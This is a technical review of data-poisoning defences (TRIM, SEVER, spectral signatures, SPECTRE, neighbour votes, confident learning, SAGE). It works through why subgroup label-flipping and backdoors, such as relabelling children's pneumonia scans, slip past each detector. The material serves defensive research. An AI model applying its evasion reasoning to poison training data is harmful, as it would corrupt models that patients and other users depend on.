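A false label usually has a high loss because it contradicts the labels of similar records. But a large network may learn a small subgroup's false labels along with the correct ones, so that both have similar losses. If false labels outnumber correct ones in the subgroup, the correct ones have the higher loss.

SEVER examines gradients instead of losses. A record's gradient describes how that record would change the model's parameters in the next training step. SEVER compares every gradient with the average, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, drops the records that lie furthest out along it, and trains again. Poison meant to ruin the whole model has to move the parameters far from where the honest records would put them, so its gradients tend to stand out. But forty records that change the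 model's answer for one kind of face may add too little variation to determine that direction. If so, the direction reflects some difference among honest records, and SEVER drops the wrong records.

Jagielski and colleagues gave both defences the exact number of poisoned records to measure their best possible performance, and limited them to five rounds because training took so long. A real developer would have to guess the number, and would leave poison in the data if the guess was too low or remove honest records if it was too high.

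The table shows target damage, in percentage points, for the small face model. The subgroups are the four worst-hit clusters at each poisoning rate, so a column may refer to different clusters in different rows.

| α | Defence | Worst-hit cluster | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | TRIM | 1 | 12 | 3 | −7 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | SEVER | −2 | 13 | 8 | −1 | 4.5 |
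| 1 | None | 26 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 19.0 |
| 1 | TRIM | 16 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 1 | SEVER | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | None | 48 | 31 | 29 | 24 | 33.0 |
| 2 | TRIM | −2 | 6 | 19 | 26 | 12.3 |
| 2 | SEVER | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 |

At α = 2, TRIM cut the damage to the worst-hit cluster from 48 points to −2, so the model did slightly better there than it would have without poison. TRIM failed to repair the fourth cluster, where the damage rose from 24 points to 26. That rise is probably noise, since one test photograph is worth 2 or 3 points in clusters this small.

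Jagielski and colleagues fairly call both defences inconsistent, although the average results look better than that suggests. TRIM lowered the damage in 9 of the 12 cases and SEVER in 11. A developer who ran either defence would still not know which subgroups it had repaired. Results on the film reviews were weaker. At α = 2, TRIM did not reduce the damage to the small review model and reduced it by only about 8% in the large one.

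### How TRIM can remove the honest records

When poison outnumbers the honest records in a subgroup, TRIM can make the attack worse. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with invented data. The data has three subgroups of 20 records each, and an attacker adds 30 falsely labelled records to one of them. The developer trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a probability for each class.

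The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the model cannot tell the members of the attacked subgroup apart and must give them all the same probabilities. Of the 50 records in the subgroup, 20 have the correct label, A, and 30 have the false label, B. Training then settles on a probability of 30/50 = 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a record's label, so

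loss of an honest record = −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92

loss of a poisoned record = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

TRIM is configured for 30 poisoned records among the 90, so it drops the 30 with the highest loss. If the model has learned the other two subgroups well, their losses are close to zero, and all 30 dropped records come from the attacked subgroup. TRIM drops the 20 honest records first, then 10 of the poisoned ones. In that subgroup, the next model is trained only on records labelled B, so it predicts B with near certainty. The honest records now have a very high loss, and TRIM drops them again in every later round. The defence reduces the share of correct labels in the subgroup from 40% to zero, and the low loss on the remaining records gives the developer no sign of a problem.

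With 10 poisoned records instead of 30, the honest records would have a loss of −ln(2/3) ≈ 0.41 and the poisoned ones −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10, so TRIM would remove the right ten. In this simplified case, TRIM works if α is below 1 and backfires if it is above 1. TRIM did better on the face model, where it repaired the worst-hit cluster at α = 2, presumably because correctly labelled faces outside the cluster also influenced what the model learned about the faces inside it. Jagielski and colleagues report similar reversals for SEVER.

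### Activation clustering

Activation clustering divides the representations of one class at a time into two clusters and treats the smaller cluster as suspect. Such a division always produces a smaller part, whether or not there is any poison. The usual algorithm, k-means, looks for the division that most reduces the squared distances between records and their cluster's centre. Dividing N records into groups of a and b, with centres a distance D apart, reduces the total by

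(a × b / N) × D².

Suppose a class has 3,500 honest photographs and 40 poisoned ones. Separating the two groups reduces the total squared distance that k-means minimises by about 40 × D², where D is the distance between their centres. Dividing the class into equal halves, such as older and younger people, reduces it by 885 × d², where d is the distance between the centres of the halves. Isolating the poison therefore gives the lower total only if D is more than about 4.7 times d. A trigger that the network has learned to rely on might create such a gap, but forty ordinary photographs with the wrong label are less likely to.

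### Spectral signatures

*Spectral signatures* also works on one class at a time. As the 2018 paper that introduced it, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), describes, the defender trains a network, collects the representations of all records with a given label and subtracts their average. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction v in which the representations vary most. Each record's score is

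s(x) = |(r(x) − r̄) · v|,

where r(x) is its representation and r̄ is the class average. The defender removes the records with the highest scores and trains again.

This worked very well against backdoors in CIFAR-10. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* reports that when the poison amounted to 10% of a class, or about 500 images, one round of removal left at most seven poisoned images in each of the eight attacks in its main results. The retrained networks misclassified images with a trigger at a rate within 1% of a clean network's, according to the paper. It attributes the method's success to training, which amplifies the trigger's signal because a trigger alone is enough to determine the label. The method failed on raw pixels, where nothing had amplified the signal.

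Variety among clean records did not necessarily hide the poisoned ones. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added cars with a trigger, the method still removed every poisoned car. But cars differ much more from cats and dogs than a falsely labelled face differs from other faces.

The poison's share of the class also matters. Suppose poison makes up a fraction ε of the class, its centre lies a distance D from the centre of the honest records, and both groups have variance u along the line that joins the centres. The variance of the whole class along that line is

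u + ε(1 − ε)D².

The line becomes the main direction only if this sum exceeds L, the largest variance of the class in any other direction. If u = 1 and L = 4, poison that makes up 10% of the class must lie about 6 units away. At 1%, roughly the share that 40 poisoned photographs make up in a class of 3,500, the distance must be about 17 units.

### Much honest data removed, little damage repaired

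Jagielski and colleagues ran both backdoor defences on the worst-hit cluster of the small face model (α = 1) and of the large review model (α = 2). The table gives damage in percentage points. The fourth column is an approximation derived from the cluster sizes they report.

| Data and defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Share of removed records that were poisoned | Target damage before and after | Collateral damage with the defence |
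|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 2% | 22.2, 18.8 | 3.8 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 2% | 22.2, 29.0 | 1.5 |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 3% | 50.6, 47.7 | 1.3 |
| Reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 2% | 50.6, 51.7 | 0.6 |

Activation clustering removed every poisoned face, but it took out a quarter of the training set to do so. Of about 40 poisoned photographs and 7,000 honest ones, it removed some 1,800, about 98% of them honest. The damage fell by only 3.4 points, or roughly one test photograph. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this small improvement to the loss of so much training data. The removed photographs may well have included many honest ones of the same kind of face, leaving the model little from which to relearn the right answer. With the defence in place, the error rate on everyone else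 was also 3.8 points higher than without any attack.

The same result would be rather good for a developer who planned to have people recheck the suspicious photographs instead of deleting them. The reviewers would need to look at 1,800 photographs rather than about 7,040, and would miss none of the poison.

Spectral signatures would not have helped much with rechecking the reviews. The defence removed 13.3% of the poison there, which is no better than chance, since deleting 15% of the data at random should remove about 15% of the poison. On faces it found 45% of the poison, three times what chance would give, yet the measured damage increased by 6.8 points. That increase amounts to only about two photographs, so it may be accidental.

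The small face model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers retrained only its last layer. The earlier layers computed the same representation for a photograph whatever its label, so training could not have amplified anything in them that distinguished the poisoned photographs. This cannot fully explain the poor results, because both defences also did badly on the large review model, in which the researchers retrained every block.

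### What filtering costs honest minorities

The clean records that a filter removes are not a random sample. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured which groups are harmed most by EPIc, a 2022 defence that repeatedly removes records whose gradients are unlike those of other records. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The rarest combination is a water bird on land.

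EPIc removed nearly all the poison, but it removed clean images of water birds on land at a similar rate. It removed clean images with common combinations of bird and background much less often. The same pattern held for subgroup poisoning, a backdoor and an attack on chosen inputs.

To see how this affected the model, the researchers compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove records of the under-represented groups. On a 10% sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that the model had to classify as blond or not blond, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 40.5% with ordinary EPIc and 54.8% with the protected version. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 94.0% and 93.9%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the filter did no harm.

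That test used a backdoor. For subgroup poisoning in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 59.1% with protection and 55.3% without. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by about 3 points, so the difference is only suggestive. When the researchers forced EPIc to remove the minority records as early as possible, worst-group accuracy was 48.1%. Counting false alarms separately within each honest group, as Bi and colleagues advise, would reveal the problem if the developer knows the groups.

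Conversely, a developer who tries to protect minorities can end up strengthening the poison. Just Train Twice (JTT) is meant to improve accuracy on rare groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to them. It trains one model, then trains again with extra weight on the records the first model got wrong. Under subgroup poisoning in Waterbirds, JTT gave extra weight to 94.6% of the rarest honest group and 98.2% of the poison. The attacked group's accuracy fell by 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when the researchers kept the poison from getting extra weight.

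The 0.8% figure also weakens the case for EPIc as a defence. The attack did practically no damage to its target with EPIc, but it seems it would have done very little without it. The attack targeted a common group, and the poison made up only 2% of the training set. Jagielski's clusters were far smaller, with at least one poisoned record for every two clean ones.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a result about the loss of poisoned records. Suppose an attacker flips labels in the group on which the model performs best, and poison is rare enough that the model remains more confident in that group's correct labels than in any group's false ones. Then the model gives the poisoned records' labels a lower average probability than the labels of any honest group, including minorities. If the probabilities vary little within each group, a poisoned record will almost always have a higher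 loss than an honest minority record.

This is a problem for JTT, because any loss threshold low enough to include the minority will also include the poison. It is less of a problem for a filter such as TRIM than the researchers' discussion suggests, because the filter would remove the poison first, and a defender who knew when to stop could spare the minority. But the proof's assumption about the model's confidence can fail in a small subgroup where false labels outnumber correct ones, as it does in the example with 20 honest and 30 poisoned records.

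Comparing the data with a small set of verified records might protect minorities better. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect existing detectors of this type, which use 10 to 1,000 clean records, to have the same fault, because a random sample of that size contains few members of a rare group. They suggest balancing the verified set across groups but did not test this. The developer would have to know in advance which groups to include.

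### SPECTRE

Several later detectors address the weakness of spectral signatures when poison is scarce. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that the original method failed against a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 64 to 256 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. It removed clean images instead, and the backdoor worked better than with no defence.

Their remedy is to rescale the representations so that the honest records vary equally in every direction. In the formula above, this makes L equal to u. The poison then needs no great distance to affect the main direction, although random variation can still hide a small shift. SPECTRE proceeds in four steps:

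1. Reduce the representations of one class to a small number of dimensions.
2. Estimate the average and spread of the honest records, using statistical methods that a small share of poison can't distort much.
3. Rescale all the records by these estimates.
4. Score each record by how far out it lies, with more weight on the directions in which the rescaled data still varies unusually, and remove the highest-scoring records.

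SPECTRE removes one and a half times as many records as the defender expects to be poisoned, so the defender again has to estimate how many are poisoned. In a backdoor test with about 62 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, SPECTRE missed only five. It would have removed about 93 images, of which about 57, or roughly 60%, were poisoned. In the subgroup attacks, 2% or 3% of the removed records were poisoned. The difference comes partly from knowing how much poison to expect and partly from the backdoor's trigger.

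Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE only on attacks that use triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it independently, also with triggers, on models trained on a few synthetic images that summarise a larger dataset. The results were uneven, and SPECTRE could not separate poisoned from clean records on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that it was not a reliable defence against their attack.

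Small subgroups pose two further problems for SPECTRE. Its estimates need many clean records per class, and the theory behind them assumes that those records follow a normal distribution, which they don't when the class contains a distinctive minority. After rescaling, such a minority might stand out as clearly as poison would.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer research still focuses on triggers. For instance, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models that process program code. In those models, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for every backdoor tested to succeed every time.

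*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) takes a more general approach and does not limit the attacker's computing power. It starts from the premise that effective poison must be statistically related to the clean data, and its method looks for evidence of that relationship to decide whether somebody has poisoned a data source that was once clean. This could suit a hospital that suspects a recent intrusion, but it is less suitable if the labels for one group of patients were wrong from the beginning.

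Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, study poison without a trigger. Their attacker takes images of something the model is not supposed to recognise and labels them as a known class. A building's access system might then learn to admit a kind of person or vehicle that nobody had approved.

Their detector, LC-CSO, needs no training data, only the finished model and 30 clean examples of each known class. From these examples it works out which internal features the model normally uses for each class. It then searches for an artificial input that the model assigns confidently to a known class even though the input has almost none of the usual features of any class. Formally, the search minimises

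C(z) + βH(z),

where C(z) measures how closely the input z matches the known classes' features, H(z) measures the model's uncertainty about its class, and β sets the balance between them. A clean model should have no such input. If the search finds one, the class to which the model assigns it is probably the one that absorbed the hidden images.

Yang and colleagues poison far more training data in their experiments than the subgroup attacks do. They relabel every image of a class, which in CIFAR-10 means 5,000 images, while the subgroup attack that caused 74 points of damage there used 126. A poisoned subgroup can also share features with a known class. For example, a child's chest X-ray with signs of pneumonia has many of the features that the model uses for pneumonia in adults. LC-CSO steers its search away from the features of known classes, so it would probably steer away from the poisoned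 subgroup too.

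## Label checks that compare a record with its neighbours

Comparing a record with the most similar records can expose a false label when those records are labelled correctly. If an attacker has relabelled most of them too, the false label matches theirs. Concentrating false labels in one subgroup therefore makes each of them look more plausible.

### Relabelling by majority vote

Paudice and colleagues correct labels by letting nearby records vote. For each training record, their method works as follows:

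1. Find the k other records whose features lie closest to it.
2. Find the most common label among those neighbours, and the share of them that have it.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the record this label. Otherwise leave it alone.

The experiments used breast-cancer data, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam, and trained a linear classifier on only 100 records at a time. The attack flipped the labels that would most reduce overall accuracy. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error rate by 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on spam. With the vote (η = 0.5), the error rate was about the same as without poison on the cancer data and spam, and slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, the vote made the classifier slightly worse, possibly because it relabelled some clean records where the two classes overlap.

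The experiment favoured the defender, because the researchers chose k using 100 validation records that the attacker could not alter, as many as there were training records. The vote also relies on aggressive attacks flipping records far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all the neighbours have correct labels. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated poisoned records for future research, and expected that detecting them would take more advanced techniques.

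### Deep k-NN

In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compare records by their representations instead of their raw features. Their defence removes a record if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours.

This check was developed against a different kind of poison, in which the labels are correct but the images have been slightly altered. In one version, the attacker wants the model to mistake a particular aeroplane for a frog, and so alters photographs of frogs to bring their representations close to that aeroplane's. The photographs still look like frogs to a person, but their neighbours in the network's representation are aeroplanes, so a vote among those neighbours' labels can expose them.

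The researchers tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10. In the first, they made 16 sets of 50 poisoned images and set k to 5,000, the number of training images in each class. The defence removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. In the second, they added five poisoned images at a time to a set of about 500 images, with k set to 50. Over 102 trials, the defence removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. No attack succeeded against the defended models.

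Peri and colleagues recommend making k more than twice the number of poisoned records. If there are n poisoned records, each has at most n − 1 poisoned neighbours, which is less than half of k when k is greater than 2n. With a smaller k, a tight cluster of poisoned records can fill the whole neighbourhood and pass as clean. The defender doesn't know n, so the researchers suggest setting k between one and two times the class size.

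A large k helps only if clean records nearby outnumber the poisoned ones. When the class under attack had less than 70% as many images as the others, the defence became less reliable. Copying that class's images until all classes were the same size fixed this. Copying would not help a small subgroup inside a large class, because copying the whole class leaves the subgroup's share of it unchanged.

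Later results were much less favourable. Han and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images per attack, and on average it found only 19 to 219 of them, depending on the attack. The poisoned images could not have formed a majority of the neighbours, because k was set to 5,000. More likely, many were missed because they still lay among images with the same label in the defender's network. Removing so few was still often enough to stop the attack, and at most 20% of attempts succeeded afterwards.

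### How many neighbours are poisoned

Take an isolated subgroup, one whose members are so far from all other records that their nearest neighbours are always each other. If it has m honest records and an attacker adds αm falsely labelled ones, the false share of a typical neighbourhood is

αm / (m + αm) = α / (1 + α).

The share in any one neighbourhood can be higher or lower than this. The table shows how often a majority of the neighbours carry the false label if they are drawn at random from the subgroup.

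| α | False share of neighbours | False label wins with 5 neighbours | False label wins with 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One third | 21% | 9% |
| 1 | One half | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Two thirds | 79% | 91% |

At α = 0.5, relabelling with 15 neighbours reduces the share of false labels in the subgroup from 33% to about 9%. At α = 2, it increases the share from 67% to about 91%, because the vote gives most of the honest records the false label. The turning point is α = 1, as it was for TRIM in the simplified example. Using more neighbours makes the reduction larger below that point and the increase larger above it.

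A higher threshold does not solve this. With many neighbours and η = 0.75, the vote would seldom change an honest label at α = 2, because only about two thirds of the neighbours have the false label. But it would also seldom correct a false label at α = 0.5, because only about two thirds have the correct one.

Few subgroups are completely isolated. Let w be the share of neighbours that come from outside the subgroup, and q the share of those outsiders that have the same label as the poison. The false label's share of the vote is then

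(1 − w) × α / (1 + α) + w × q.

If the outsiders belong to the subgroup's true class and have correct labels, q = 0. At α = 2, the vote then favours the correct label once more than a quarter of the neighbours are outsiders. If the outsiders all belong to the class that the attacker used as the false label, q = 1, and their correct labels add votes for the false label. At α = 0.5, the vote then favours the false label once more than a quarter of the neighbours are outsiders.

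This could easily happen with the children's X-rays if the network's representation reflects age more strongly than disease. Suppose a sick child's 15 nearest neighbours are ten sick children and five healthy ones. If an attacker has relabelled a third of the sick children as "no finding", that label gets about 3.3 false votes and five correct ones, a narrow majority of the 15.

Images outside a cluster affect the vote most when k is large. The CIFAR-10 cluster with 74 points of damage had 126 honest images and 126 poisoned ones, in a training set with about 2,500 images per class. With k = 2,500, at most 251 of an image's neighbours can come from the cluster, so the surrounding images decide the vote. If most of them have the cluster's true label, the vote flags the false labels. If most belong to another class, it flags the cluster's honest images, whatever the attacker has done. Jagielski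 and colleagues did not include a neighbour vote among the four defences, so their results do not show which case is more common.

### Neighbours in a poisoned representation

The vote also depends on which network computes the representations used to find similar records. In the tests by Peri and colleagues, that network had been trained on clean data. A developer whose only network was trained on the suspect labels may get very different neighbours.

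Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested a neighbour check on a backdoor attack that changes only labels. The attack changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, nearly all of them from dog to cat. They scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, and evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

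The AUROC was 0.546 with representations from the network trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with representations from DINOv2, a public image network trained without any of these labels. As a control, the researchers retrained the first network on clean labels, which gave 0.995. The poor result therefore came from fitting the false labels. Training had moved the representations of the relabelled dogs towards those of the cats, so that cats became their neighbours.

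DINOv2 had an advantage here because it already distinguishes the kinds of image in CIFAR-10 very well. Dey and Islam caution that medical scans may not form such clear neighbourhoods. A good representation also does not correct wrong labels. The attack relabelled about 28% of the dogs, so a clear majority kept their correct labels, but a subgroup attack may not leave such a majority.

Some false labels would look plausible even if every other label were correct. Using the DINOv2 representations and the original labels, Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs for which at least half the nearest neighbours were cats. If someone relabelled just one of those dogs as a cat, the neighbours' vote would support the change. No truck had that many deer among its neighbours. Dey and Islam note that these counts understate the problem when many labels in one region are flipped, because mislabelled neighbours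 then add votes for the false label.

### Confident learning

Another type of label check asks how often people confuse one class with another. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate this from a model's predictions, without any verified labels:

1. Divide the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, and repeat until every record has predictions from a model that did not train on it.
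2. For each class j, compute a threshold t_j, the average probability that the model gives to j among records labelled j.
3. Count a record as truly belonging to class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If several classes pass, choose the one with the highest probability. If none does, leave the record out of the count.
4. Flag the record if the chosen class differs from its label.

Separate thresholds stop the method from favouring classes the model is generally overconfident about. The counts also show which classes people mix up. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

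The method assumes that errors depend on a record's true class and not on its other features:

P(given label | true class, features) = P(given label | true class).

The method assumes that every leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar, although leopards may be mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs. Given this assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate enough and that no class receives another class's label at a higher rate than that other class does. In their CIFAR-10 tests, they generated errors to match the assumption, at random within each class.

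Subgroup poisoning breaks the assumption that all scans showing the same condition are equally likely to have a false label. Suppose a collection has 10,000 healthy scans and 10,000 scans that show pneumonia, 600 of them from children. An attacker changes the labels of 400 of the children's pneumonia scans to "no finding". The error rate across all pneumonia scans is 4%. If the risk were equal, about 24 of the false labels would be on children's scans and 376 on adults' scans, but here all 400 are on children's scans.

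Suppose the model can tell children from adults and gives the right class a probability of 0.95 for everyone except sick children. Two thirds of the sick children are labelled "no finding", so the model learns to give sick children a probability of about 0.67 for "no finding" and 0.33 for "pneumonia". Both thresholds are about 0.94. Confident learning flags none of the 400 falsely labelled children, because each would need a probability of 0.94 for "pneumonia" and has only 0.33. Ranking the records by the probability of their given label would be worse, since the 200 correctly labelled sick children, at 0.33, would rank as more suspicious than the 400 falsely labelled ones, at 0.67.

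The default rule can fail even when most labels in the subgroup are correct. If the attacker flips only 120 of the 600 labels, the model gives sick children a probability of about 0.8 for "pneumonia", still below the threshold. The simpler rule of flagging every record whose most probable class differs from its label would catch the flipped records.

If the model did not learn to treat children separately, it would give them the same 0.95 as adults, and confident learning would flag every false label, but the attack would also have done little damage. A developer might catch a damaging attack by using a simpler model for the check than for the final product, since confident learning works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues found smaller models less susceptible to subgroup poisoning, so the idea is plausible, but it would need testing.

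### Tests on errors that people made

People's mistakes also depend on features, because a blurred photograph is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. Confident learning can still detect these mistakes well. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with several sets of human labels and with random errors. Confident learning separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.967 to 0.998, and 92% to 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

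A method can reach an AUROC this high and still miss a subgroup. If 3% of the wrong labels belonged to one subgroup and the method ranked them as less suspicious than every correct label, but ranked the other 97% as more suspicious than every correct label, the AUROC would be 0.97.

The results were far worse on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents sorted by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed 40,000 test pages and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. Confident learning estimated that only 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on which of eleven models supplied the predictions. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the errors. One possible reason is that the models had learned to repeat some of the labellers' habitual mistakes.

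*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which how well label checks worked on tabular data depended heavily on the type of error, the structure of the features and the balance between classes. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a check will work on another.

Even when a method finds most of the errors, removing them may also improve the final model less than the detection score suggests. In the dog and cat attack, Dey and Islam used each method with the DINOv2 representations to select the 2,728 most suspicious images, then removed those images and retrained the model. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on about 95% of images with the trigger.

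| Method | AUROC | Backdoor success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The method with the lowest AUROC gave the best protection. AUROC covers the whole ranking, but a defender acts only on the most suspicious few per cent of records. Among those, the comparison with class averages found about twice as much poison as confident learning. These figures come from a backdoor attack, but the distinction matters for subgroups too, because a check could find most of the false labels in a collection and still leave one subgroup badly damaged.

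### Comparing records with verified examples

If false labels can outvote correct ones, a defender can compare records with verified examples instead of with one another. For some learners, a defender provably needs outside information of this kind. Han and colleagues designed their method, SAGE, to work with very few verified examples. On CIFAR-10 it used 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two images that an inspector had confirmed as poisoned.

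SAGE begins with a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, to place images of the same class close together. It doesn't retrain this network on the suspect data. For each suspect image x, it computes

score(x) = Σ w_j g_j / Σ w_j,

where each sum runs over the verified examples. The marker g_j is 1 if example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight w_j grows exponentially with the similarity between x and that example. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. With two poisoned and 20 clean examples, the poisoned ones must therefore get at least ten times as much weight each, on average, as the clean ones.

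Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three attacks that target a single chosen image, each at three strengths. In every setting, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. It removed about 770 to 1,000 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. SAGE reduced the attacks' success rate from 15% to 100% of trials without a defence to at most 5%. The model's accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

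On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but attack success fell from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoors in CIFAR-10, SAGE reduced attack success from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Picking the clean examples at random, without balancing the classes, increased the number of clean images wrongly removed roughly eightfold or more.

None of these tests involved subgroup poisoning. Every attack left the labels correct, and the attacks without a trigger each targeted a single image. SAGE may also handle flipped labels poorly, because its formula uses the image and ignores the label. A correctly labelled scan and a falsely labelled one of the same kind would get similar scores. If an inspector confirmed two poisoned scans of sick children, SAGE might flag most sick children's scans, including correctly labelled ones. A hospital could therefore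 use the flags to choose which scans to reread, but not which to delete.

A check for flipped labels has to compare each record's label with the verified labels of similar records, so the verified set must include members of the poisoned subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 0.5% of a collection, a random sample of 100 records has a 61% chance of containing none of its members. A sample needs about 600 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a comparison with a single verified neighbour is unreliable.

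The verified labels also have to be correct. Han and colleagues cite an earlier test of five defences that rely on a set of clean examples. All five failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and one did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

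## A proof that some learners cannot be defended without outside information

In simplified examples, TRIM and the neighbour vote both treat the false labels as correct once these outnumber the true ones in a subgroup. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for one simple kind of learner, no algorithm can avoid this error, because the training data doesn't contain enough information to tell which labels are false.

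### Learners that treat each subgroup separately

The proof concerns data from k non-overlapping subgroups. The learner is given each record's subgroup, but not how common each subgroup is in the population. Each record is labeled A or B, and honest labels within a subgroup may differ. The learner chooses one label for each subgroup and assigns it to every new member.

Such a learner is "locally dependent" if its choice for a subgroup depends only on the labels of training records from that subgroup. The proof also requires it to make as few training errors as possible, so it picks the more common label in each subgroup. In the hospital example, it would decide about sick children using only the labels on their scans, regardless of what it had learned from adults.

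The theorem has two parts:

- For any training set of n records, an attacker can add at most n/k records and leave the learner with a less than even chance of returning its original answers.
- If the smallest subgroup makes up a share α of the population, fewer than 2αn added records are enough, with probability at least 1 − e^(−αn/2).

The α in this theorem is a subgroup's share of the data, not the poisoning rate.

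The argument is easiest to follow when all honest labels in the smallest subgroup agree:

1. The k subgroups share n records, so the smallest has at most n/k. Call its size m, and suppose that all m records have the correct label A.
2. The attacker adds m records with the same features and the label B.
3. The same data would have resulted if B were correct and an attacker had added the m records labelled A.
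4. The learner receives identical data in both cases, so it answers A with the same probability, p. It is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, and these cannot both be above one half.

Filtering the subgroup first does not help if the filter also relies only on this data, because it would remove the same records in both cases.

Equal numbers of A and B labels give a tie, which is not quite enough for the theorem as stated. A learner that breaks ties with a coin toss keeps its original answer with probability one half, and one that always chooses A in a tie is unharmed when A is correct. One more false label makes either learner answer B, so the limit should be n/k + 1. The attacker needs fewer false labels if the honest labels already disagree. For example, if eight honest labels are A and two are B, adding seven more B labels is enough.

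A learner that predicted the less common label would resist this attack, but a single false record in an otherwise uniform subgroup would mislead it.

### Twenty false records among a thousand

Jagielski and colleagues give an example with n = 1,000, k = 5 and a smallest subgroup that makes up 1% of the population. The first part of the theorem allows for up to 200 added records, because five equal subgroups would have 200 each. The second part uses the 1% share to give a smaller number. The smallest subgroup should have about ten honest records, so 20 false ones will outnumber them unless the sample contains unusually many. The researchers calculate that the attack succeeds with probability 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99.3%.

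That figure comes from a formula stronger than the standard Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a count far exceeds its expected value. For a count of at least twice the expected value, the standard bound is

(e/4)^(αn) = (e/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.021,

so it guarantees success only about 98% of the time. The example itself is sound. Calculated directly, the chance of 20 or more honest records is about 0.3%, so 20 false ones outnumber them in about 99.7% of samples. In a typical sample, 11 would do.

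The paper's general formula is slightly wrong, however. For a subgroup with 30 expected records in a very large dataset, it gives the chance of more than 60 as about 0.31 in a million, but the true figure is about 0.45. Replacing e^(−αn/2) with (e/4)^(αn) corrects the error and hardly changes the practical conclusion.

### Why ignoring small groups is costly

A developer could try to avoid the problem by refusing to learn from subgroups with only a few records. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that this can make a model much less accurate. The argument applies to data with a long tail, in which a few kinds of record are common and many are rare. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings.

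Suppose the training data contains one record from some subgroup. The subgroup may supply about one in n future inputs, in which case learning the label improves accuracy by roughly 1/n, or it may be so rare that the label hardly matters. The learner cannot tell which from a single record, so it does best to fit the labels of all such records, including outliers and some with wrong labels.

Feldman's result puts a price on leaving them out:

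extra error ≥ τ₁ × the number of single-record subgroups whose label the model gets wrong,

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears once in the data. He works through an example with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 records, in which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only one from their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Ignoring those records affects 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8%, of future inputs. With ten classes, guesses are right about a tenth of the time, so the error rate rises by about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of 15%.

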